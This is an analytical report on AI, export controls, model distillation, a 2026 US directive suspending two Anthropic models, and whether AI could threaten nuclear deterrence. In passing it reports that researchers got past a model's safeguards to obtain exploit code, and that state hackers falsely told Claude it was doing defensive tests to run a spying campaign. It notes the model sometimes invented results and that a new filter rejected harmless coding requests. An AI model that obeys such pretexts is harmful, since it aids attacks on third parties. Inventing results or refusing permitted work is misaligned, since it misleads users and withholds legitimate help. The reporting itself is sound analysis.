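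Wars produce data much faster than peacetime does. By late 2024 OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had stored two million hours of footage. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in January 2026 that allies would be able to train models on the country's combat data, so Britain, France and the United States could learn from a war their own forces are not fighting. Russia collects its own footage. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it must rely on exercises, simulations and whatever Russia shares. However, footage of tanks in Ukraine would do little to help anyone find submarines in the Pacific.

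Data laws mostly cover personal and commercial information. Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has restricted deals that would give China, Russia, North Korea and three other countries access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. American companies may not sell such data to buyers linked to those countries, and they must take security precautions before giving a Chinese supplier or employee access. For precise location data, "bulk" means more than 1,000 devices, but the rule sets no minimum for locations at listed government sites or for data marketed as covering government staff.

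Location data can matter to nuclear forces. In January 2025 Le Monde showed that sailors from France's missile submarines had posted runs near their base on Strava, a fitness app. Gaps in a sailor's runs revealed when a submarine was on patrol. The American rule would not have prevented this, because it covers Americans' data and the sailors had published their own data.

China restricts exports of what its laws call "important data". Since 2017 operators of critical infrastructure have needed a government security assessment before sending such data abroad, and the Data Security Law of 2021 extended the controls to other companies. China relaxed the procedure for ordinary business data in 2024. Its restrictions have also made China harder to study. In late 2021 Chinese companies that received position signals from ships near the coast stopped sharing most of them with foreign tracking services.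 In 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that China had limited foreign access to some company and academic databases, partly in response to American think-tank research on its military technology. With less evidence about the PLA, American planners may be more inclined to assume the worst.

### The control on model parameters

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American rule to require export licences for the parameters, or weights, of the most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion word fragments, would have just exceeded this threshold (6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶).

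BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) would also have applied American law to model parameters that a foreign data centre produced with controlled chips, including fine-tuned or compressed versions. Companies from favoured countries could have kept copies in secure buildings outside China and other embargoed countries.

The US AI diffusion rule exempted open-weight models, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. According to National Law Review, the rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced open-weight model. A Chinese laboratory could therefore have loosened the American control by publishing the weights of a large enough model.

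This exemption followed from a general problem with controlling software. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires regulators to consider whether a technology is being developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would work. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, which is why agencies have imposed so few. The government never enforced the control on parameters, and the November 2026 chip rule removed it.

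Without a licence requirement, secrecy is the main protection for a closed model. A trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each fill one terabyte, which an intruder could copy in a little over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. But a state that can accept a lag of a few months doesn't need to steal a model, because it can download an open-weight one such as Kimi K3.

That supply may not last. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a statement supporting open models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those their attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski add that Beijing could stop its companies from publishing future models.

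### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, gives a developer some of a closed model's abilities without access to its parameters. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

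The number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models gained. If each of the 16 million exchanges was 1,000 word-fragments long, together they would contain 16 billion fragments, or 0.16 per cent of a 10-trillion-fragment training set. Distillation on that scale could not replace the initial training, which needs the most chips, but it could still help a great deal in post-training, where a smaller number of good examples can change how a model behaves.

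In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation and promised to help American companies identify it, as AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reported. The day before, a House committee had advanced a bill to list those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls driven by American unease about China's open models.

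The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios acknowledged that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals. He also warned that the copiers can strip out the safeguards, according to ASIS International, a security professionals' association. An armed force might find a somewhat weaker model that never refuses a request more useful than a better one that does.

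A state can also use an American model directly. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Anthropic's model, Claude, that it was doing defensive security tests, then left 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to it. They broke into only a few of the targets and had to check Claude's work because it sometimes invented results. Woodward and Rogoyski caution that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's account of the campaign's success.

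### The directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and blocked many requests related to hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work.

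Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, after the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

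Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. The second lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm found no precedent for applying the second power to every foreigner in the world.

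The directive also treated using a model over the internet as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

Anthropic already barred users in China, so the directive mainly affected countries that Washington was not trying to weaken. Users in Britain, France and India lost access along with everyone else. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

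Blocking Fable probably didn't deny a rival much. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The case for restricting Mythos was stronger, because Anthropic said Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also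 rejected harmless coding requests more often.

### What states without frontier developers can secure

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, conclude that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence and that a foreign government can withdraw that access within days. They think no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to independent frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts. The cost of the largest training runs has been rising by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 each year.

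Followers do benefit from better methods. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. A determined state could therefore build last year's model, but its adversaries might have this year's. They recommend buying more limited kinds of independence:

| What a state can control | Rough cost | What it protects against |
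|---|---|---|
| Its own data centres for running open-weight or licensed models | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Losing access to a foreign model |
| Sensitive data and the right to audit systems | Modest | Foreign access to that data |
| Models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers |
| Testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Being unable to judge or use what it buys |

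They also advise governments to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different countries, keep an open-weight model on their own machines, and practise switching to it. A government needs servers as well as the model file. Running Kimi K3 on the recommended 64 accelerators takes eight ordinary servers, and smugglers could supply that many even to an embargoed state.

A model somewhat behind the frontier can sort security alerts and review code. Woodward and Rogoyski call this "a floor, not parity", because an attacker with a frontier model might find flaws that the defender's model misses. They therefore want dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, including advance consultation and published criteria for restrictions.

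Such guarantees may not satisfy anyone. The United States long kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signals, and Europe built its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski expect dependence on AI to encourage countries to duplicate systems in the same way. They accept that June 2026 is a single case and might be an aberration, but argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works.

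### People and know-how

Under American law, an employer in the United States who shows a foreign national controlled technology or source code, or discusses it with them, is deemed to have exported it to that person's country. A Chinese engineer at an American chip company may therefore need a licence to see designs that an American colleague can see without one. Permanent residents are exempt, and so is most university research intended for publication. The June directive went further by requiring licences just to use a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationalities.

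Visa rules can withhold expertise by keeping foreign students and researchers out of a country's laboratories. Since June 2020 the United States has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support military-civil fusion. CSET estimated in 2021 that the rule would exclude 3,000 to 5,000 students a year. North Koreans face the broadest restrictions. In 2016 the UN Security Council told member states not to teach them subjects that could help the country's nuclear or missile programmes, including advanced computer simulation.

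Joint research is harder to restrict because its results are usually public. The United States has put the seven Chinese universities with the closest ties to the defence industry on the Entity List, but an American professor can still write a paper with a colleague at one of them if neither shares controlled technology. In 2025 the House committee on China identified about 1,400 papers, published over two years, from Pentagon-funded research with Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations with ties to China's military, though the count does not show how many of the papers helped the PLA.

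Expertise matters most in work that published papers do not fully explain, such as keeping thousands of chips working together through a long training run. Engineers who have done it remember which approaches failed and can use that knowledge at a new employer. Some also copy files. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres while working with Chinese companies.

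Excluding people can also send their expertise to a rival. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California whom it suspected of being a communist. It let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead the Chinese missile programme. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89 per cent between 2017 and 2025, and by 80 per cent in 2025 alone.

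China also depends less than it once did on researchers trained abroad. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work. Visa limits could not have kept those researchers from acquiring their skills.

China has begun to restrict its own experts and companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. In 2020 China added the kind of recommendation algorithm that TikTok uses to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of the app. In January 2026 its Commerce Ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, complied with China's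 export laws. These measures may keep some know-how in China, but travel limits make it harder for Chinese researchers to learn from colleagues abroad.

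## Whether an AI lead could expose a rival's nuclear forces

A large lead in AI would probably help a nuclear-armed state find and hit more of a rival's nuclear weapons. According to most technical studies, it is unlikely to let the attacker destroy all of them, because the attack also depends on sensors, missiles and factories, and the defender has cheap ways to hide its weapons.

The debate is older than current AI. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that computers were undermining the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening them against attack and concealing them. In their summary for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, they predicted that the strongest states would keep their arsenals secure but weaker states would struggle to do so.

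In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks a disarming attack has always been too expensive rather than physically impossible. He expects AI-assisted engineering to cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. A state with a large AI lead could then afford the satellites, underwater drones and interceptors needed for such an attack, while its rival still paid the old prices.

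Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued the opposite in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a podcast. They expect AI to help an attacker in many ways but think deterrence will probably hold. The attacker would have to find and destroy every kind of weapon at almost the same moment, without a rehearsal, while the defender did everything it could to stop it.

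### Silos

Silos cannot hide, so they rely on concrete and steel. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If each warhead's result is independent, the number needed for a 99 per cent chance fell from 49 to 2:

- 1985: 1 − 0.91⁴⁹ ≈ 0.99
- 2017: 1 − 0.10² = 0.99

The improvement came from better missile guidance and more accurate submarine navigation. AI may refine both, but the main gain came before frontier models existed.

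Attacking silos still takes many warheads. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of Pimpale's argument, cites a 2006 calculation by Lieber and Press that the United States would need 2,890 warheads to destroy Russia's fixed nuclear targets. The United States now deploys 1,770. Greater accuracy would reduce the number needed, and the country has been free to load more warheads from its stockpile since New START expired.

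Accuracy also allows smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks they could cut deaths in such an attack from millions to tens of thousands, which might make a leader more willing to order it.

The defender's main answer is to launch on warning. Pimpale estimates that missiles fired on low trajectories from submarines near the coast could reach inland silos within ten minutes. The Pentagon assesses that a Chinese alert takes three to four minutes to reach a command centre, which would leave leaders about six minutes to decide and launch. Pimpale doubts that any government could do this in under 15 minutes. A government could save time by deciding in advance how to respond, but a false alarm would then be more likely to start a war.

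A safer response is to build more silos than missiles. An attacker that could not tell which silos were empty would have to use two warheads against every one.

### Mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks. To destroy one, an attacker has to know where the truck will be when the warhead arrives. Half an hour after a satellite sees it, a truck driving at 50 kilometres an hour in open country could be anywhere within 25 kilometres of that spot, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres (π × 25²). Halving the time between sighting and impact would cut that area to a quarter.

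AI can shorten the delay. Winter-Levy says that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives foreign engineers pictures for training recognition software. But software cannot find launchers in places that no sensor covers. In *Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald calculated that tracking launchers by radar would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

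If Pimpale is right about costs, that price could fall to a few tens of billions, which the United States could easily afford. Pimpale notes that the country already plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. MacDonald's stronger objection is that countermeasures are cheap or already available. Lalwani's examples include netting over roads, decoy vehicles and weapons that disable satellites. Moving at night or under cloud would hide launchers from cameras but not from radar. If a country with 100 launchers built four convincing decoys for each, an attacker would have to follow 500 vehicles. Driving faster also helps, because doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area in which it could be after a given time.

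These measures work only if armed forces use them. MacDonald's *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* argues that other researchers underestimate mobile missiles by assuming that their crews will operate them badly. The Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin is more cautious in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*. Li doubts that a proposed American radar system could follow China's DF-31 launchers continuously, but does not think the launchers are guaranteed to survive, because the United States has so many warheads to use against them.

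Mobile launchers are easiest to destroy in peacetime, when, as Pimpale notes, Russia and China keep them in garrisons. A surprise attack would not need to track them. But Pimpale also expects preparations for such an attack to take months and involve several branches of the armed forces, and if word leaked, the rival would move its launchers onto the roads. A state can reduce this weakness by always keeping some launchers dispersed, but that means more accidents and a greater risk of theft.

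### Submarines

Radio waves and radar barely penetrate seawater, so navies mostly hunt submarines by sound. The best submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explains that American missile submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, which makes even the first step of a search impractical.

Any detector sensitive enough to notice a faint signal will also raise false alarms. Suppose a rival monitored 40 million square kilometres in squares of 100 square kilometres, and its software wrongly reported a submarine in one square in a thousand. Every sweep would produce 400 false contacts, compared with perhaps eight or nine American missile submarines at sea. AI could eliminate many of these false contacts by combining different sensors and following each contact over time. But Stefanick argues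 that software cannot fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean, because settings that remove more false alarms also miss more real submarines.

Pimpale proposes methods that avoid the limits of sonar. Radar satellites might detect the faint wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and satellites with lasers might detect submarines at depths of up to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. Pimpale accepts that none of these methods would be enough alone, but thinks together they could expose a rival's submarines within two to four years if AI removed the delays in design and production.

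Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Of the technologies he studied, only AI applied to passive sonar (which listens without sending out sound) would improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. The two disagree less about AI than about whether wakes and lasers can reveal a submarine that is trying to stay hidden. Making the satellites ten times cheaper will not help if those methods cannot detect it.

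Cold War history gives some reason for caution about assuming that missile submarines are safe. Lieber and Press write that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. American submarines were quieter, Soviet ones had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But this success depended on Soviet weaknesses that the American fleet does not share. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable.

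Chinese and Russian submarines are easier to detect, so they stay in protected areas near home, where ships, aircraft, mines and fixed sensors can threaten an intruder. Stefanick expects new undersea technology to help the defender more than the attacker there, because a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than near its rival's. The United States also has fewer attack submarines to hunt them, with 50 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

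China is working on underwater drones and an ocean-sensing programme called Transparent Oceans. Horowitz (2026) warned a US congressional commission that better Chinese undersea forces would make it harder to deter an attack on Taiwan, but he called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public. He was mainly concerned about American attack submarines, which have to operate near China in a war, while missile submarines can stay far away.

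Decoys can make submarines even harder to find. A loudspeaker can play recordings of a submarine, and a Modern War Institute article suggests that underwater drones could use AI to imitate a moving one. An attacker that followed a decoy might miss a submarine carrying as many as 200 warheads.

### Missile defence and the cost contest

An attacker with good missile defences would not have to destroy every weapon on the ground or at sea, so Pimpale considers missile defence what makes the plan viable. By his count, the United States has only 44 interceptors able to protect its territory from long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of success.

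These interceptors try to hit warheads in space, where a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. AI could help tell them apart, but Winter-Levy points out that AI would need good data about a rival's decoys. The rival will hide that data and might stage misleading missile tests to corrupt it.

Interceptors in orbit could attack a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released warheads or decoys. They would have only a few minutes, and most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, says that reliably stopping a single North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 interceptors. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate that a full system would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors and initially cost tens to hundreds of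 billions of dollars.

The United States would also have to keep replacing interceptors as they fell out of orbit. Pimpale envisions about 100,000 interceptors. If each lasted five years, that would mean launching 20,000 replacements a year.

Pimpale illustrates the cost contest with a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. At those prices, the attacker's rival can always afford to build more missiles than the attacker can stop. He then supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile's stays the same, making interceptors the better bargain. But that is a hundredfold cut, and he forecasts a tenfold one, which would bring the interceptor's price down only to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Defence would still cost more than the missiles if it took several interceptors to stop each one.

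Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve by automating office work. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Production and launch make up 31 per cent of one company's spending and 51 per cent of the other's, and the rest goes on research, sales and administration. If AI made the rest free, their costs would fall only two- to threefold. For a tenfold cut, they would also have to reduce production and launch costs by about 70 to 80 per cent.

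Pimpale replies that the parts they buy would become cheaper too. A star tracker, which measures the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its materials may cost a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for engineering and testing, which AI could do more cheaply. Military hardware may offer larger savings because it involves more paperwork and more staff with security clearances. These are good reasons to expect lower prices, but they do not establish a tenfold fall.

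The forecast also assumes that the rival's costs do not fall. That assumption is more plausible for Russia than for China, whose best public models are only months behind American ones and whose factories could use them. If AI cut both sides' costs tenfold, an interceptor would still cost ten times as much as a missile.

Stein and colleagues think Russia and China could easily find effective countermeasures to interceptors in orbit. They could launch many missiles from one area at once, use missiles whose engines burn for less time, or attack the interceptors. They could also use weapons other than ballistic missiles, as Russia plans to do with its Poseidon torpedo.

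### Command networks

AI could first help an attacker target the computers and radio links that carry warnings and launch orders. Finding software flaws requires no new satellites or factories, and AI models already do it well. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and the hardest to assess because governments keep the details secret.

An attacker would have to disable many systems. Lalwani puts the number in the American nuclear command network at more than 150, while the Modern War Institute article gives an estimate of more than 250. Such systems include satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers, and some bunkers in various countries are about 700 metres underground. Many of the systems have backups that use different software or none.

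A cyberattack would therefore be more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. A delay could still matter if it kept missiles in their silos until the attacker's warheads arrived. But a British submarine commander who concludes that an attack has destroyed the country can open a letter with the prime minister's final instructions, and Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system for passing launch authority down if the leadership is dead.

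The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and the defender might mistake an intrusion for the start of an attack. The attacker would have to practise on a copy built from incomplete intelligence. Goldstein and Salib (2025) add in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the weapons themselves use fairly simple technology and are not connected to a network, so hackers would have to target the system that transmits the orders.

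Defenders can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own networks. They can also let more officers authorise a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires unless somebody regularly cancels it, though Goldstein and Salib consider such measures extraordinarily dangerous.

### How sure an attacker could be

A very high success rate against each weapon can still leave a large chance of failure overall. Suppose a state has 300 launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance that none survives is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. For a state with 50 launchers, it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent.

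Missile defence improves the attacker's chances. If ten warheads survive and the attacker fires four interceptors at each, using Pimpale's 55 per cent success rate:

- Chance that one warhead gets past all four: 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.041
- Chance that none of the ten gets through: (1 − 0.041)¹⁰ ≈ 66 per cent

The attacker would use 40 of its 44 interceptors and still have about a one-in-three chance of losing at least one city. If the same share of a 50-warhead arsenal survived, only one or two warheads would be left. Firing four interceptors at each of two warheads would stop both 92 per cent of the time and leave the attacker 36 interceptors for further shots.

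The next table combines the two calculations for a case in which each launcher carries one warhead, the attacker has four interceptors for every surviving launcher, and there are no decoys.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | None of 300 survives | None of 50 survives | None of 300 gets through | None of 50 gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Under 0.1% | 8% | 54% | 90% |
| 99% | 5% | 61% | 88% | 98% |
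| 99.9% | 74% | 95% | 99% | Over 99% |

A cautious attacker would not assume that its failures to find launchers are independent. If a new kind of netting hides one launcher from the software, it will probably hide others everywhere. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the attacker has overlooked a set of tunnels with launchers inside, its chance of destroying every launcher cannot exceed 90 per cent, however well it does against the ones it knows about. Missing even one submarine could also leave it facing dozens of warheads.

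A leader would also have to believe the estimate. Nobody can rehearse a disarming attack on a real arsenal, so the 99 per cent figure would come from models and exercises. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question a report that an AI system had found all of China's nuclear weapons.

Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large nuclear arsenal would be of little use, because the remaining tenth could still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long favoured limiting the damage a rival could do, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, an AI lead that fell well short of enabling a perfect strike could still give the United States more leverage in a crisis, or make its rival fear that it had.

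### Secret gains and a weakness in cryptography

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident that deterrence would hold if AI improved very quickly. They think the outcome depends on whether the leading state turns better AI into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, its rivals' forces may be vulnerable for a time, and those rivals might consider preventive action before that period begins.

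Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could be ready for a disarming strike in two to five years. He expected AI to complete software tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that public models already succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The software part of his forecast is therefore ahead of schedule, but there is no comparable evidence yet that satellites and interceptors are becoming ten times cheaper.

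Rivals would notice tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit and have time to respond, but they might miss an improvement in how the United States analyses data it already collects. Winter-Levy thinks such hidden improvements could create more dangerous periods of vulnerability than a visible build-up.

OpenAI and Anthropic's discovery of weaknesses in internet cryptography, announced on 5 December 2026, is a hidden gain of this kind. The companies told the US government before they told the public, and have kept their methods secret. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. The National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts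 to prevent cryptography attacks*.

No public information connects these weaknesses to any country's nuclear command network. The announcement shows only that one country's companies and government can keep an important technical secret for a time. A foreign government cannot tell from the announcement which of its systems, if any, are affected, and a cautious one might assume the worst.

The advantage may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a laboratory elsewhere could too. The announcement also gave other countries a reason to change their encryption sooner. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a report that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. They appear to have continued, arguing that a halt would not stop adversaries from making similar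 discoveries.

### What chip controls can and cannot affect

Restricted chips matter far more for some parts of a disarming attack than for others:

| Target or task | What more AI chips would help with | What the attacker would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | Modest improvements in guidance and planning | Accurate missiles and enough warheads |
| Mobile launchers | Sorting huge numbers of images quickly | Satellites, rockets to launch them and labelled images |
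| Submarines | Filtering sonar data and designing better drones | Sensors, recordings, attack submarines and access to patrol areas |
| Missile defence | Designing interceptors and recognising decoys | Factories, frequent launches and realistic tests |
| Command networks | Searching for software flaws on a large scale | Access to isolated networks and knowledge of how they work |

Denying China chips does little to make its nuclear weapons easier to destroy, because China can build decoys, tunnels and extra silos without Nvidia's processors. But a shortage of chips could slow China's efforts to find flaws in its own command software, or to learn which decoys would fool an American recognition system.

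The controls could do more to limit China's threat to American forces, but the size of the ocean and the quietness of American submarines already give the United States strong protection. Chips would matter most if Pimpale is right that large numbers of AI systems working as engineers can make weapons much cheaper, since running those systems would take enormous computing power. In that case, chip controls would widen the part of the gap that he considers most dangerous.

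Pimpale thinks a slower AI race would favour China because of its greater industrial capacity. If production is harder to automate than design, a country with more factories and slightly worse models might build satellites and missiles faster than the AI leader.

### Tests that would move the dispute

Prices will provide some of the earliest evidence on Pimpale's central claim. The claim would look much stronger if American companies began delivering military satellites or interceptors at a tenth of today's cost, especially if Chinese prices did not also fall. Cutting design work from years to weeks would be weaker evidence if the finished product still cost nearly as much.

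The most useful test of missile defence would be to try to stop several missiles launched together, with decoys the defending crew had never seen and no advance notice of the launch time. Stopping a single target on a known path is weak evidence that a defence could stop a large attack. The number of interceptors the United States puts into orbit, and how often it has to replace them, would show whether it can sustain the kind of system Pimpale describes.

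The United States could test whether mobile launchers can be tracked from space by having one team hide trucks on US territory with nets, tunnels and decoys while another team tried to follow them by satellite. If the searchers kept track of nearly every truck for several days, MacDonald's confidence in cheap countermeasures would be misplaced. If repeatable tests showed that satellites could find a slow, deep submarine in ordinary weather, they would be strong evidence against Sanchez's view.

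Governments would probably keep such results secret, so outsiders may have to judge from what navies buy and how they operate. Stefanick notes that a new class of missile submarine has been the US Navy's top priority since 2013. The navy knows more than any outsider about finding submarines, and it still plans to rely on them for decades. If it began escorting them with warships, or moved many of their warheads to land-based missiles and bombers, that would suggest it had learned of a serious threat.

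## How China reads the gap and how it has responded

A government may fear for its nuclear forces even if most technical studies conclude that those forces would survive an attack. Chinese leaders say openly that the United States is trying to hold back China's development, and Chinese military and academic writers warn that American AI could weaken China's ability to retaliate. There is much less evidence that anyone in Beijing thinks a shortage of chips endangers China's nuclear weapons. China had also begun to expand its arsenal before the United States tightened its controls on chip exports in October 2022.

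### Containment and vulnerability

President Xi Jinping has accused Western countries of "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression." Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, quotes this accusation in *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) and writes that Beijing sees tighter export controls as part of an effort to deny China's right to develop. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected when Washington restricted the rental of advanced chips in November 2026, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

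Official statements about American military AI are vaguer. In November 2025 the Chinese government published its first arms control white paper to include a chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI. It named military uses of these technologies, along with missile defence, as new shocks to strategic stability. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University explains in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2025) that Beijing blames the "unilateralism" of certain countries more than the technologies themselves. Beijing's complaint is general and does not go as far as claiming that AI would let the United States disarm China.

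Military and academic writers go further, according to Alex Lewis Richter's survey of Chinese publications for the Jamestown Foundation. In 2021 an opinion article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, warned that drone swarms could get through air defences and strike first at China's means of nuclear retaliation. In March 2025 the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies published an analysis predicting that China would respond to American plans to use AI in nuclear command by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences. This is unusually direct for a Chinese source, but it is an academic prediction made years after the build-up began.

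Neither complaint implies that chip controls make China's nuclear weapons less safe. To argue that, a Chinese writer would have to say that the PLA cannot protect its launchers, submarines or command networks without better chips. The writers in Richter's survey worry about how the United States will use AI rather than what China cannot build. Zhao describes a less direct connection, in which export controls add to a general sense of threat and Chinese leaders respond with more nuclear weapons. They could do so without believing that AI endangers China's missiles.

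### What Chinese experts expect AI to do

In 2018 two researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing wrote that AI had made China and Russia more worried about American tracking of their mobile launchers. Lora Saalman summarises their report in her SIPRI study *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). The researchers argued that even if AI did not make a disarming attack possible, a country that doubted its ability to retaliate might feel pressure to strike first or to deploy unsafe AI. As remedies, they suggested attacking the enemy's sensors, fooling its software and using deception. But they also thought that better reconnaissance could reassure rivals who would otherwise guess at each other's intentions.

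A more sceptical 2020 article in a Chinese journal of international studies argued that drones with conventional warheads cannot destroy hardened silos and have shorter ranges than ballistic missiles. It added that they would have difficulty reaching launchers in mountain caves or submarines in the open ocean. It also argued that no country was likely to be able to deploy enough underwater drones to search so much sea. Sanchez reached a similar conclusion about missile submarines.

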